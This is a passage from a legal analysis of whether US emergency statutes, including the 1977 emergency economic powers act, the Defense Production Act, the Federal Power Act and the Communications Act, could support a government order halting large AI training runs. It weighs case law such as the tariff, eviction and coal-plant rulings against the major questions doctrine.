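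*Trump v. Hawaii* (2018) is the most generous modern reading of such wording. Immigration law lets the President suspend the entry of any class of foreigners for as long as he "shall deem necessary" whenever he "finds" that their entry would be "detrimental to the interests of the United States". He may instead impose any restrictions on their entry that he "may deem to be appropriate". In 2017 President Trump restricted entry from eight countries, most of them with Muslim majorities, after government agencies reviewed how well other countries shared information about their citizens.

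The Supreme Court upheld the restrictions by five votes to four. Roberts wrote that the provision "exudes deference to the President in every clause". It leaves him to decide whether to suspend entry, whose entry, for how long and on what conditions. He only had to make the finding first, which he had done in a 12-page proclamation. Roberts doubted that judges could demand a fuller explanation, and he did not apply the major questions doctrine.

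### Whether "deems necessary" can be clear authorization

These cases give the government an argument that could help it defend a halt under some other emergency statute. The major questions doctrine requires clear authorization, and the government could argue that a statute letting an official take whatever action he deems necessary clearly authorizes him to choose the action. Kavanaugh wrote that the doctrine requires no magic words, Gorsuch denied that it sets a "magic-words test", and Barrett thinks "less obvious" clues can be enough. In *Learning Resources*, six justices went further and treated discretionary wording as a reason a statute could allow import fees without mentioning them.

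The difficulty is that the government has already lost with such wording twice, over the eviction ban and the student loans. If "in his judgment" or "deems necessary" could supply clear authorization on its own, both measures should have survived. It helps to set the four cases side by side and look at the action that each statute names:

| Order | Action the statute names | What the official did | Result |
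|---|---|---|---|
| Oil fees | "adjust the imports" | Charged for imported oil | Upheld |
| Entry restrictions | "suspend the entry" of foreigners | Restricted entry from eight countries | Upheld |
| Eviction ban | Regulations to stop disease spreading, with inspection and fumigation as examples | Stopped landlords from evicting tenants | Blocked |
| Student loans | "waive or modify" loan rules | Canceled up to $20,000 of debt per borrower | Struck down |

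In the two cases the government won, the order was a form of the action Congress had named, and the discretionary words governed when the President could act, against whom, for how long and by what method. In the two it lost, the Court decided that the official had taken a different kind of action, so his discretion did not apply.

"Deems necessary" is therefore better read as mostly governing how an official may use a power that Congress has granted. It can widen his choice of methods, as it did for the oil fees, but it does not extend the power to a new subject. This reading also helps explain the majority's contrast between the two trade statutes. Section 232(b) names imports as the target and lets the President freely choose the means. A fee on each barrel acts directly on that target.

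Some justices may not read even an express grant of discretion as allowing a halt. Gorsuch relied on an 1857 Alabama case about a town whose charter let officials make whatever rules "shall appear to them requisite and necessary" for its welfare, and expressly let them license liquor sales. They set the price of a license at $1,000 and jailed a man who had not paid the fine for selling without one. The court freed him, reasoning that so high a price amounted to a ban and that the charter granted no express power to prohibit. If a federal court reasoned the same way, a statute that let an official regulate AI training "as he deems necessary" might still not let him stop it. No other justice joined Gorsuch's opinion, though, and Barrett wrote that state cases like this one show only a background convention for reading delegations.

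The government's two wins may also have limited value as precedent, because both orders dealt with what crosses the border, where courts give Presidents the most discretion, and both cases came before *West Virginia* set out the doctrine in its current form. Roberts called *Algonquin* a limited holding and declined to extend it.

None of the cases in the table involved a statute that names the regulated activity exactly but lets the official choose the measure. A law that let the President take any action he deems necessary over large computing facilities would test how courts treat that combination. It would probably support the narrow order, since stopping one training run for 30 days is a plausible way to control a facility. The broad order would be closer to the Alabama liquor fee.

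*Learning Resources* would very likely have come out the same way if Chevron had survived. Gorsuch wrote that the end of Chevron removed a conflict with the major questions doctrine, but the pandemic cases suggest that the doctrine already prevailed over Chevron for large orders.

### The case for a halt under the 1977 Act

The 1977 Act does not say "deems necessary", so the government could not base an argument on that phrase here. The closest phrase lets the President act "by means of instructions, licenses, or otherwise". Kavanaugh called this wording similarly expansive, but it did not persuade the majority. The government would have to rely on the Act's nine verbs and its list of dealings in property.

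The Act's wording supports a halt better than it supported the tariffs. The text includes both "prevent or prohibit" and "use". Training a model uses chips, buildings, electricity and data, so an order to stop would prohibit that use. The government would not need to read an unstated power into a vague verb, which was the main fault in the tariff case.

The argument about milder measures is also stronger for a training halt than for tariffs. The Act lets Presidents freeze property completely. A 30-day ban on one use of that property is a milder measure of the same kind, so Roberts's objection to tariffs does not apply to it. Nor would the ban raise the plurality's concern about Congress losing control of taxation.

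### The limits on the Act

The first obstacle is that the Act requires a threat that comes substantially from abroad. If testers found that an American model could help someone build a weapon or might escape its developer's control, that danger would begin in an American data center. The government could instead cite the foreign threat of spies who might steal the model or groups who might misuse it. But the Act allows only measures that "deal with" the threat the President has declared, and better security would deal with theft more directly than a halt would.

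Courts may take the words "deal with" seriously. When the Court of International Trade ruled against the tariffs in 2025, it held that the ones aimed at drug trafficking did not deal with the drugs, because they only put pressure on foreign governments to act. The Supreme Court decided the case on the meaning of "regulate" and did not rule on this point. A halt is more directly connected to its target than those tariffs were, but the government would still need to explain why stopping an American company is a way of dealing with foreigners.

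Another problem is that the Act covers only property in which a foreign country or foreign national has "any interest". Some training runs would clearly qualify, such as one on servers that a foreign company owns. For many others, the government would have to argue that foreign investors have an interest in everything the developer owns. Under ordinary company law, owning shares in a company does not give an investor an interest in its computers.

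There is some support for a looser reading of the Act. In 2002 the Seventh Circuit let the government use it to freeze the assets of an Islamic charity incorporated in Illinois, because foreigners benefited from them. A foreign investor also benefits from a company's property, in a sense. But if that were enough, the President could use the Act to control almost any large American company, since most have some foreign shareholders. A court would have good reason to hesitate before accepting that. The majority in *Learning Resources* described the Act's powers as ways of sanctioning foreigners or controlling Americans "engaged in foreign commerce". Justice Jackson, who also consulted the committee reports, found that Congress had meant to let the President freeze or control foreign property.

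Congress has also barred the President from using the Act to restrict, directly or indirectly, the import or export of information and informational materials in any format. In 2020 two federal trial judges relied on this exemption to block restrictions on TikTok, the Chinese-owned video app. The exemption probably does not protect a training run itself, because a run inside the United States neither imports nor exports anything. But it would make an order harder to defend if the order tried to restrict training indirectly, for example by cutting off text or images from abroad. It could also undermine the claim that the foreign threat lies in what the model would later send overseas. It is unsettled whether the exemption covers a model's weights, the numbers that training produces. The exemption does not cover some materials that export-control law already restricts.

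### The two orders under the Act

The narrow order could succeed if, for example, a fund controlled by a hostile government owned the servers for one training run and intelligence officials believed it planned to copy the finished model. The threat and the property would both be foreign, and a ban on using the servers would prevent the model from being created where the fund could take it. Presidents already use the Act in similar ways. It would be hard to call a 30-day order of this kind a major question, though the breadth of the claimed power would still count against the order.

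The same order would be much weaker without the foreign fund. If officials are worried about what the model can do, regardless of who owns the servers, the Act contains a verb that covers the order but little else to support it. They might find a minor foreign interest somewhere in the developer's supply chain, but a judge would probably ask how that interest relates to the danger.

The broad order would probably count as a major question. It would stop an entire industry's largest projects for three months, and the government would be claiming the power to do the same to any activity that uses partly foreign property. The Act's history would also count against the order. Presidents have used the Act several times a year for decades, so if it let them suspend a whole field of research at home, one of them would probably have tried. Kavanaugh, who would have upheld the tariffs, lists the sudden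 use of an old, generally worded statute as the doctrine's main target. The government could correctly answer that "prohibit" is a clear word, but a court could still doubt whether Congress meant the prohibition to cover domestic research.

A court might not need the doctrine to reject the broad order. The order covers every US developer, including one with American owners, American servers and no foreign investors. The Act does not reach that developer's property, so an ordinary reading of the statute, like Kagan's in the tariff case, would defeat at least part of the order. The President could limit the order to training runs that involve foreign property, but developers could then escape it by buying out the foreign interest, and he might be unable to stop the most dangerous run.

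## The Defense Production Act and its power to allocate materials and services

The Defense Production Act does not require a foreign threat, and it covers property that belongs entirely to Americans, so it avoids the two limits that cause the most trouble under the 1977 Act. Congress passed it in September 1950, early in the Korean War, so that the President could turn American industry to military production. Presidents have since used it to address many other shortages, and in February 2026 the Pentagon threatened to use it on an AI developer.

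### What section 101 allows

Section 101, titled *Priority in contracts and orders* in the U.S. Code, gives the President two powers. He may set priorities by requiring a company to perform contracts he deems "necessary or appropriate to promote the national defense" before its other contracts, and to accept such contracts if he finds it capable of performing them. He may also allocate "materials, services, and facilities" in whatever manner, on whatever conditions and to whatever extent he deems necessary or appropriate for the same purpose.

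A priority changes the order in which a company serves its customers. If the Army places a priority contract for trucks, the manufacturer must build those trucks before the ones it has promised to a delivery firm. An allocation sets how much of something each user or use will get, whether or not anyone has signed a contract. The allocation power covers materials and facilities, and Congress added services in 1991. AI training depends on all three, since chips are materials, a data center is a facility, and rented computing is a service.

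The Act's allocation provision has the most generous wording of any statute considered so far. It combines "appropriate", one of Roberts's own examples of a flexible word, with "deem", which would very probably satisfy Thapar's strict test. A court would therefore give the President wide discretion over how and how much to allocate, but would still decide for itself what "allocate" and "national defense" mean.

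The Act defines national defense broadly, to include military and energy production, homeland security, emergency preparedness and the protection of critical infrastructure such as power grids. Congress has gradually expanded the definition, and the Congressional Research Service (2020) notes that the President can now use the Act for natural hazards, terrorist attacks and other national emergencies. Grabow (2026), in *The Defense Production Act*, complains that both parties have used this "ever-expanding definition" to subsidize favored industries. If officials had evidence that a model could break into the control systems of power plants, stopping it would easily count as protecting critical infrastructure, so the definition is probably not the main obstacle to a halt.

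A restriction from 1953 is more of a problem. As the Korean War was ending, Congress kept the section's powers for defense production but largely withdrew them from the civilian market. The President may not use them to control the "general distribution" of a material in that market unless he finds two things:

- The material is scarce, critical and essential to the national defense.
- The national defense cannot get what it needs of the material without disrupting normal distribution badly enough to cause appreciable hardship.

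The Congressional Research Service's *The DPA Modernization Act of 2026* (2026) describes these findings as a condition for using the Act's priority and allocation powers. But the Act's text requires them only for control of general distribution, and it mentions only a "material", not services or facilities. The government could argue that an order about rented computing needs no findings, although a judge may be reluctant to let it avoid the restriction by calling chips a service.

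The findings can be short. In March 2020, President Trump found in a single sentence that the health resources needed against COVID-19, including protective equipment and ventilators, met both criteria. He then let the Secretary of Health and Human Services add other items.

Presidents usually delegate these powers. Under the Code of Federal Regulations' *Defense Priorities and Allocations System*, the Commerce Department runs the system for industrial goods and lets other agencies, such as the Defense Department, place priority contracts. Each department with delegated power must issue rules, after public notice and comment, on how it will use that power in both emergencies and ordinary times. A halt issued through Commerce would therefore have to follow Commerce's rules and survive arbitrary-and-capricious review. The President could avoid most of these requirements by making the decision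 himself.

### In force until December 11, 2026

Most of the Act expires unless Congress renews it, and recent renewals have been short. The main powers lapsed on September 30, 2025. Congress revived them that November, but only until January 30, 2026, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Reauthorizing the Defense Production Act* (2025). In December, Congress extended them to September 30, 2026.

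A stopgap spending law has since moved the Act's expiration date again. The Senate Appropriations Committee's *Authorizing Extensions* (2026), a draft of part of that law, replaces September 30 with December 11, 2026, and the American Subcontractors Association's *Congress Advances Stopgap Funding Bill Through December 11* lists the Act among the laws the bill covers. The Senate passed the bill 90–6 and the House 370–48, and it became law in early September, as GovCon Wire's *New CR Blocks New Defense Production Starts* reports.

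Congress may not extend the Act again. It used its annual defense bill to renew the Act in December 2025, but Legal 500's *The 2026 Midterms And The National Security Outlook* (2026) described the next defense bill as facing an "uncertain and politically complicated future" after the November elections. If Congress does not renew the Act by December 11, the general powers in section 101 lapse. A 90-day order signed in late November would run well beyond that date, and developers could argue that the order expired with the statute.

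A few provisions do not expire, including the rules on voluntary agreements between companies and the power to block foreign purchases of American businesses. Section 101 also contains a separate power to allocate materials, equipment and services to maximize domestic energy supplies. That power lasts unless Congress expressly ends it, but it has little to do with AI training.

A House bill, H.R. 7688, would renew the Act until September 2031 and narrow section 101 by letting the President set priorities only during a national emergency he had declared, a declared natural disaster or a public health emergency. This limit would do little to prevent an AI halt, since Presidents declare national emergencies easily and often. A House committee approved the bill 41–0 in April 2026, but by mid-August no senator had introduced a matching bill.

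### Seventy-five years of making and moving things

Nearly every well-known use of the Act has aimed to get more of something or get it sooner. NDIA, a defense industry association, credits the priority system with getting body armor and mine-resistant vehicles to troops faster. The Jerusalem Post's *Pete Hegseth, officials weighed using emergency law to reinstate Nvidia's Huang* mentions ventilators from General Motors in 2020, fire hoses in 2021 and baby formula in 2022. The Congressional Record's 2026 index entry *Defense Production Act* lists House remarks on an Energy Department order to restart oil production at a pipeline in California.

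The government has occasionally used the allocation power to forbid companies to do things they had been free to do, and a government lawyer would emphasize those cases. During the Korean War, officials limited how much steel, copper and aluminum manufacturers could use for civilian goods. In April 2020, the Federal Emergency Management Agency used the power to stop companies from exporting certain masks and gloves without its approval. Both measures were meant to make goods available to someone else, such as a weapons factory or an American hospital. An order to stop AI training because the resulting model might be dangerous would not have that purpose.

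The federal government has not used the Act to halt AI training either. In October 2023 President Biden used it to require developers to report training runs above 10^26 operations, the same threshold as in the broad order. They had to tell the government how they protected the model and what their safety tests had found. This requirement rested on the Act's power to collect information from industry, not on section 101. President Trump revoked it on his first day in office in January 2025, before any court had ruled on it. Developers challenging the broad order would point out that the government last used the Act on runs of this size only to require reports.

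In February 2026 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth threatened to use the Act for the opposite of a halt, to compel Anthropic to supply its Claude models to the military without limits on their use. Anthropic did not want the models used for mass domestic surveillance or fully autonomous weapons. It refused, and the Pentagon designated it a supply-chain risk instead. The threat was never tested in court. Section 101 clearly lets the President require a company to fill military orders for a product first, but Anthropic could have argued that a model without its restrictions was a different product, which it had never offered.

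The *Washington Post* reported that Hegseth and his deputy considered using the Act to make Nvidia, the leading maker of AI chips, take back Jensen Huang as chief executive, according to a *Jerusalem Post* article published on November 26, 2026. The Act gives the President no say over who runs a company, but an official told the *Washington Post* that the government could have used it to put pressure on Nvidia's board by pushing the company into less profitable military work. A Pentagon official denied that anyone had proposed this.

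If the report is accurate, it suggests how the Act might slow AI training without an order to stop. A developer that expected a series of unprofitable military contracts might agree to pause a training run, and a court would then have no order to review.

### Whether an allocation can stop a training run

Congress did not define "allocate", and the government can reasonably argue that the power to allocate includes the power to allocate nothing to a particular use. The utilities that challenged President Ford's oil fees accepted that his power to "adjust" imports let him cut them to zero. Section 101 also lets the President set conditions, so he could perhaps let a data center keep running only if nobody trains a large model there. Commerce's regulations also support the government's argument, because they provide for directives that can require a company to stop or reduce production of an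 item, or not to use particular materials, services or facilities.

The developer would reply that to allocate something is to distribute it, and that an order leaving chips idle distributes nothing. The Act's codified statement of policy supports this, because it refers to the "diversion of certain materials and facilities from ordinary use to national defense purposes" when defense needs cannot otherwise be met in time. Idle chips have left ordinary use but have not gone to any defense purpose. The Act also expressly bans hoarding materials that the President has designated as scarce, which shows that Congress could write a prohibition when it wanted one.

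The developer has the better reading when an order only stops an activity. Commerce's directives fit that reading, because a department that moves a scarce material from one use to another must be able to tell the first user to stop. This does not imply that Commerce may stop a use that competes with no defense need. The end of Chevron could matter here, because Commerce made its rules after notice and comment, and courts might once have deferred to a broad reading of an undefined word like "allocate."

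The government would be in a much stronger position if it needed the computers. Suppose testers found that a developer's existing model could discover serious flaws in the software that runs hospitals and water systems. The Department of Homeland Security might want a large data center for 30 days to find and repair those flaws before an attacker exploited them. It could place a priority contract for the developer's data center, and the developer would have to suspend its training run. That is an ordinary use of section 101, and it would have nearly the same effect as the narrow order.

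An order allocating computing to the government would not have quite the same effect as a halt to training, because the government would have to pay for the computing and use it, and the developer could move its run to other machines if it could find them. The government's need for the computing would also have to be genuine. In 2019 the Supreme Court rejected the Commerce Department's stated reason for adding a citizenship question to the census because the evidence showed it was contrived. An agency's order could fail in the same way if internal messages showed that officials only wanted the training to stop and thought of a use for the computers afterward.

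The broad order has no such route. The government could not plausibly need the machines behind every large training run in the country for 90 days. The order also would not give it those machines, since developers could keep using them to serve customers or to train models just below the threshold. The order would probably count as controlling the general distribution of chips in the civilian market, so the President would have to make both findings. He could truthfully say that advanced chips are scarce, but he would struggle to say that the national defense needs the chips that the order leaves free. A finding about the danger of AI models would not substitute for either finding the statute requires.

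The Act offers developers a way to stop together by choice. It lets the government and private firms form voluntary agreements to help provide for the national defense, and it gives companies that follow an approved agreement a defense against antitrust suits. CBS News' *Trump invokes Defense Production Act to boost weapons manufacturing* reports that the Trump administration used this provision for munitions supply in 2026. Competitors who agreed among themselves to stop training for three months might worry about antitrust law. An agreement under the Act could reduce that worry, but any developer could decline to join.

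### Whether mobilization is a major question

Even the Act's traditional uses may face more lawsuits than they once did. In *Is Mobilization a Major Question?*, published in the National Defense University's *Joint Force Quarterly*, Ward (2025) imagines a confrontation with China in 2027. The President uses the Act to make the largest defense contractors build new weapons ahead of older ones and of some foreign orders. The contractors, who get about 40 percent of their revenue from foreign customers, sue under the major questions doctrine, and the lengthy case delays mobilization.

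Ward, who runs an industrial policy division at the Pentagon, has three main reasons for worry. First, courts have decided very few cases about the Act, because the government has not used it on a wartime scale since the Korean War. Second, the Act's phrase "necessary or appropriate to promote the national defense" resembles the broad wording that courts found insufficient in the pandemic cases. Third, the sums would be large. Judging by the amounts at stake in the eviction and student-loan cases, Ward finds it hard to think of a serious program to rebuild American industry that would not qualify as major. He admits that dollar thresholds oversimplify the doctrine.

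He adds that the end of Chevron leaves Commerce's priority rules open to challenge, since nobody knows whether a court would agree with Commerce's reading of the Act. He cites the law professor Kristen Eichensehr, who thinks the effects on foreign relations are "more likely to be ripples than waves." But he doubts that a court would treat a forced multibillion-dollar order to an American company as a matter of foreign relations.

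The contractors' case looks weaker than Ward suggests. The 2026 tariff ruling supports part of it, since three justices refused to exempt emergency statutes from the major questions doctrine. But section 101 contains almost the same "deems necessary" wording that the majority found missing from the 1977 Act. In Ward's scenario, the President would be telling contractors which orders to fill first, which is exactly the action Congress named. The cost may make the question major, but section 101 authorizes the action about as clearly as a statute can.

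His fear of delay also seems overstated. A priority order would stay in force unless a judge blocked it, and the tariffs stayed in force throughout the litigation.

Truman's lawyers relied on no statute in the 1952 steel seizure case, so it is more useful as a warning about acting without one than as a guide to what section 101 means. Ward, however, treats the case as evidence of the Act's outer limits.

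Ward's argument is much more convincing when applied to the broad order. That order would be very costly, and it would rest on an unfamiliar reading of "allocate" that no President has used to suspend a field of research. As Ward warns, it would use general wording to settle a major question, without the clear authorization that protects ordinary mobilization. His remedy would help here as well. He wants the Pentagon to tell Congress exactly what it might do under the Act, and Congress to revise any wording too vague to support those plans. The renewal due by December 11 would be a natural time for Congress to say whether the Act covers AI training.

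### National security as a label

If the broad order raises a major question, the government would want to call it a matter of foreign affairs, because Justice Kavanaugh would not apply the major questions doctrine in that area. An unsigned 2026 note in the *Harvard Law Review*, *Major Questions Doctrine, Foreign Affairs, and the New Economic Statecraft*, argues that courts should not relax the doctrine for this kind of measure.

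The note's argument starts from a change in how Presidents use security statutes, which they once aimed mainly at foreign governments in particular crises, as when President Carter froze Iranian assets to help free the hostages. Recent Presidents have used the same statutes to reshape American industry. The note's example is section 721 of the Defense Production Act, which lets the President "suspend or prohibit" a foreign purchase of an American business if the purchase threatens national security. Presidents have blocked nine deals under it, seven of them after 2015, and President Biden used it on a Japanese company's $14.9 billion purchase of U.S. Steel. According to the note, administrations present such measures to voters as help for domestic industry and to judges as foreign affairs.

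Section 721 would not support either order, because it applies only to transactions with foreign buyers. Developers could still cite it as another example of Congress using the word "prohibit" in the same Act that says "allocate" in section 101. The example is weaker than the hoarding ban, because Congress added section 721 in 1988, long after it wrote the allocation power.

The tariff ruling did not settle whether the note is right, because neither view on whether the doctrine applies in foreign affairs won a majority. But a halt to computing by American companies on American soil is more domestic than a tax on imports, so the three justices who applied the doctrine to tariffs would have even more reason to apply it to the halt.

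The note's conclusion weighs more heavily against a halt than its reasoning does. The note accepts that courts traditionally deferred in foreign affairs because a sudden crisis can require expertise, speed and secrecy, but argues that a long campaign to rebuild manufacturing requires none of them. An order to stop one training run after testers found an urgent danger would require all three. A judge persuaded by the note might therefore defer more to the government on such a narrow order than on tariffs, if officials could identify a specific danger. The government would still have to explain how leaving a developer's chips idle counts as allocating them.

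## Emergency powers over electricity and communications

A large training run needs a steady supply of electricity and often network links between buildings. Two statutes from the 1930s give the executive emergency powers over those services, so the government might try to stop a run through the utility or the network. Section 202(c) of the Federal Power Act covers electricity, and section 706 of the Communications Act, which is unrelated to section 706 of the APA, covers wire and radio.

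Such a statute can be divided into three parts. The trigger is the condition that must exist before the official may act. The object is what the power covers and what the official may do to it. The discretionary wording, such as "deems necessary", lets the official choose within those limits. OSHA lost the workplace vaccine case on the trigger, because COVID-19 was not an occupational danger. The CDC lost the eviction case on the object, because a ban on evictions was not the kind of measure the statute allowed.

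| Power | Trigger | Object | Discretionary wording |
|---|---|---|---|
| Electricity, section 202(c) | War, or an emergency such as a shortage of electricity | Ordering connections, generation, delivery or transmission | "in its judgment" |
| Wire, section 706 | The President proclaims a state or threat of war | Closing a facility or station for wire communication | "if he deems it necessary" |
| Radio, section 706 | The same, or "other national emergency" | Closing a radio station | "if he deems it necessary" |

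### Why section 202(c) is a good test

Outside wartime, the Energy Department may use section 202(c) when it "determines that an emergency exists" because of a sudden rise in demand, a shortage of electricity, equipment or fuel, "or other causes". It may then order, without prior notice or a hearing, whatever temporary connections, generation or delivery of electricity "in its judgment will best meet the emergency and serve the public interest".

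Section 202(c) tests the delegation passage more directly than most emergency statutes do. The 1977 Act and the Defense Production Act give their powers to the President, whom the APA does not bind. Section 202(c) gives its power to a department, and anyone the order harms can challenge it in a federal appeals court after asking the department to reconsider. Congress also authorized the department to decide whether an emergency exists and how best to meet it. "Judgment" is one of the words that count under Thapar's strict test, and "determines" means much the same as "finds".

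The Department issued only 21 orders under this power between 1977 and 2024, all for short crises such as heat waves, floods and hurricanes, according to National Law Review's *Michigan v. DOE*. One order, described in the Congressional Research Service's *Federal Power Act*, let 17 generating units in Texas exceed pollution limits for four hours on each of two days during a heat wave in September 2023.

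President Trump declared a national energy emergency in January 2025, and the Department began using section 202(c) to keep old power plants from closing. *D.C. Circuit Rejects DOE’s Use Of Emergency Authority To Prevent Coal Plant* (2026), from the law firm Benesch, reports that the Department has issued more than 40 such orders and extensions since May 2025. Jones Day's *DOE Orders on Availability of Coal-Fired Power Plants Challenged in Court* (2026) lists orders for coal plants in Washington, Indiana and Colorado.

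The first case to reach a ruling concerned the J.H. Campbell plant in Michigan. Its owner, Consumers Energy, planned to close it on May 31, 2025. State regulators and the regional grid operator had approved the closure after checking that replacement sources would be adequate. Eight days before the planned closure, the Department ordered the plant to stay available for 90 days. In its *Order Addressing Arguments Raised on Rehearing* (2025), the Department defended its finding that parts of the Midwest faced a shortage of electricity and generating plants. It has renewed the original order every 90 days since.

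### What the D.C. Circuit said about "emergency"

Michigan, two other states and several environmental groups sued. At the argument in May 2026, Judge Pillard asked the government's lawyer what limits the Secretary's discretion to declare an emergency. The lawyer answered, according to Inside Climate News, that the order must rest on "substantial evidence commensurate with the scope of the order." That standard addresses how much evidence the Secretary needs but leaves open what the Secretary has to prove, and the case depended on that question.

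Pillard ruled against the Department on September 11, 2026, in the D.C. Circuit's *People of the State of Michigan v. United States Department of Energy* (2026). She held that section 202(c) "is best read" to require a risk of substantial harm from inadequate electricity supply. The risk must also call for immediate action by the Department rather than the states. She drew the second requirement from the structure of the Act, which leaves power plants to the states and puts section 202(c) after two milder provisions, one supporting voluntary cooperation between utilities and the other letting a state or a utility ask for federal help.

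The Department's evidence did not meet this standard. The Department had relied on a summer reliability assessment that found the region had adequate resources for peak demand. As the National Law Review recounts, the court held that the "mere possibility" of a shortfall is not an emergency when the agency gives no specifics about its severity, timing, location or likelihood. The Department's fallback argument, that most regions would face unacceptable risks within five years, was weaker still, because ordinary planning deals with such risks.

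The Department thus lost on whether an emergency existed, even though Congress had told it to make that determination. The court decided for itself what "emergency" means, then asked whether the facts in the order could amount to one. It did not reach the challengers' remaining arguments, so it did not need to decide how much freedom "in its judgment" gives the Department in choosing a response. The court's sequence matches the one in *Loper Bright*'s delegation passage.

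An AI halt under a similarly worded statute would need better evidence than the Department had. If officials said only that a model might be dangerous, their claim would be like the one about "potential" summer shortages. But the court also accepted that a failing nuclear plant could be an emergency now, even if the outage was three years away, provided that only immediate action would prevent it. The government could make the same argument about a training run if the finished model would be dangerous and stopping the run was the last reliable chance to prevent the harm.

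The part of the ruling about the states is a less useful guide to other statutes, because few of them leave so much regulation to the states.

### Whether Chevron would have saved the order

Benesch describes the case as decided under *Loper Bright*, with the judges assessing independently whether an emergency existed. The Department would probably have lost under *Chevron* too, because Pillard based her reading partly on the text's "plain meaning" and the Department had issued the order without public comment.

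The Department's own regulations also counted against its new reading. They define an emergency as "an unexpected inadequate supply of electric energy". When the Department adopted that definition in 1981, it said that section 202(c) did not let it issue orders to "replace prudent utility planning and system expansion". Because it had held that position for more than forty years, a court would have given the new reading little weight under *Skidmore*.

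Pillard based the result on text, structure and history, not on the major questions doctrine. An ordinary reading of the trigger was enough to defeat an order about a single power plant, so a developer challenging the narrow order might not need to show that it raises a major question.

### A slow remedy

The ruling came almost 16 months after the order and more than a year after the order expired. Both imagined AI orders would also have expired by then.

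The court victory did not close the plant either. On November 13, 2026, the Department issued a seventh order for Campbell, which runs until February 12, 2027. CBS News' *Defying court order, Energy Department forces Michigan coal plant to stay open* describes this as defiance, though the court had vacated only the first order and challenges to later ones were still pending. By then, Consumers Energy had spent more than $300 million keeping the plant open, according to *Over court objections, DOE issues 7th order to keep Michigan coal plant* (Walton, 2026).

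The Department has asked the full D.C. Circuit to rehear the case. *States Ask DC Circ. To Revisit DOE Coal Plant Order Ruling* (Lotshaw, 2026) reported that a group of states led by West Virginia supports the request, arguing that the ruling limits the Department's powers "at a hard moment for the grid". *Michigan Urges DC Circ. To Reject DOE Coal Plan Rehearing* (Mehta, 2026) reported on November 18 that Michigan and the environmental groups had opposed it. The panel's definition of "emergency" may therefore change.

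### Supplying power and cutting it off

All these orders made someone produce or deliver electricity. To stop a training run, the Department would instead have to cut off a customer. Section 202(c) lists connections, generation, delivery, interchange and transmission, but not disconnection.

The government's best argument would rest on the word "delivery". During a shortage, an order to deliver electricity to hospitals and homes may leave none for a data center. Like the argument about "allocate" in the Defense Production Act, this one is weak because it works only while somebody else needs the power.

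State law is a further obstacle because the Federal Power Act leaves retail service to the states. A 2025 Texas law requires new large customers, including data centers, to install equipment that lets utilities disconnect them during a shortage. Under the D.C. Circuit's reading, the Department would have no reason to step in where a state has such a tool and is willing to use it.

The Department would also have to explain a change of position. Grist's *A federal judge just told Trump there's no ‘emergency' to justify keeping* reports that the administration counted data centers' need for power as part of the emergency it cited to keep Campbell open. Treating the same need as a reason to switch off a data center would be awkward.

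Section 202(c) would not support the broad order, for two reasons. First, a danger from AI is not a shortage of electricity, and "or other causes" most naturally means other causes of a shortage. Second, even in a real shortage, an order to utilities could not single out training runs above 10^26 operations. A utility can measure how much power a data center draws, but it cannot tell whether the chips are training a model or answering users' questions. Some large data centers also generate their own power.

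The narrow order has a slightly better chance. If a severe heat wave left a region short of power and one data center was drawing several hundred megawatts, the Department might lawfully order that power delivered elsewhere. But the order should end when the shortage does, probably in hours or days. Backup generators could also keep the training run going. In the winter of 2026, the Department drafted an order to bring backup generation into use before a storm (*Energy Secretary Prepares to Unleash Backup Generation Ahead of Winter Storm Fern*). A similar order would move a data center off the grid without stopping its computers.

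A newer provision of the same Act comes closer to authorizing a halt. Under section 215A, which Congress added in 2015, the President may declare a grid security emergency over an actual or imminent attack, including a cyberattack, that would seriously disrupt the grid. The Secretary may then order measures necessary "in the judgment of the Secretary" to protect the grid. The order can apply to any "owner, user, or operator" of critical electric infrastructure, and a data center connected to the high-voltage grid is arguably a user. If a model were attacking power plants from one data center, the Secretary might be able to order that data center to disconnect. Each emergency order lasts at most 15 days, so the narrow order would require two of them, and the second would need a written directive from the President. The provision would not cover a model whose danger did not involve an attack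 on the grid.

### The power to close communication facilities

Unlike section 202(c), section 706 of the Communications Act expressly authorizes closure. After proclaiming "a state or threat of war involving the United States", the President may close "any facility or station for wire communication" and have its equipment removed, or let a government department take it over, with compensation for the owner. Congress added this power over wires in January 1942, weeks after Pearl Harbor. The power lasts until six months after the war or threat ends.

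The discretionary wording strongly favors the President, who may act "if he deems it necessary in the interest of the national security and defense". Those words would very probably satisfy the strict test, and because the President makes the decision himself, arbitrary-and-capricious review does not apply to it. A developer would gain little by arguing that closing its data center was unnecessary, and would do better to argue that no war threatened or that a data center is not a facility for wire communication.

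Most dangers from AI would be hard to describe as a "threat of war". A model that might escape its developer's control is not a hostile country, and the theft of a model by foreign spies is ordinary espionage. A court could say so by interpreting the phrase, much as the D.C. Circuit defined "emergency", without questioning the President's judgment of any fact. But during a real military confrontation, a judge would be very reluctant to contradict a proclamation that war threatened. The President might then have more freedom than under the 1977 Act, which allows only measures that "deal with" the declared threat. Under Section 706, he need only deem the closure necessary for national security and defense, so the text does not expressly require the data center to be connected to the threat of war.

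### Whether a data center is a communication facility

The Communications Act defines wire communication as the transmission of signals "of all kinds" by wire, cable or a similar connection, including all facilities and apparatus "incidental to such transmission". The government could make a respectable argument that this definition covers AI training, because thousands of chips exchange results over cables throughout a training run and could not train a large model otherwise.

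The developer would answer that the argument reverses the definition, because the Act covers equipment that is incidental to transmission, and here the cables are incidental to the computing. If sending signals between machines were enough, any office with a computer network would be a facility for wire communication, and the President could close it. A court would probably be as skeptical of that claimed power as the justices were when they asked whether the CDC could order free grocery deliveries.

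*American Library Association v. FCC* (2005) is a helpful precedent for the developer. The case concerned an FCC rule that required digital televisions and similar devices to limit the redistribution of broadcast programs. The Commission relied on the same definition and its counterpart for radio. The D.C. Circuit held that these definitions did not let the Commission regulate what a device does after the transmission is complete. By that reasoning, the President's power would cover the equipment that carries data into, out of and perhaps around a data center, but not the computation on the chips.

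Some of a data center's equipment clearly does qualify, including the fiber-optic lines that link it to the internet and to other data centers. If the government closed those lines, a training run inside one building could continue with data already stored there, though its engineers might have to work on site. A run spread over several distant buildings would have to stop because its parts could no longer exchange results.

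The radio power is easier to trigger, because a proclamation of "public peril or disaster or other national emergency" is enough, but it is even less useful for stopping training. It covers a data center's satellite link, which is a radio station, but training can continue without the link. The section also covers devices that emit electromagnetic radiation over a wide range of frequencies, and computer chips emit such radiation. But the President may close such a device only if it is suitable as a navigational aid from more than five miles away, a limit that reflects Cold War fears of bombers following American signals. He may also amend the FCC's rules for emitting devices, but only as the FCC itself could, and the FCC has no power to regulate AI training.

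### The two orders during a threat of war

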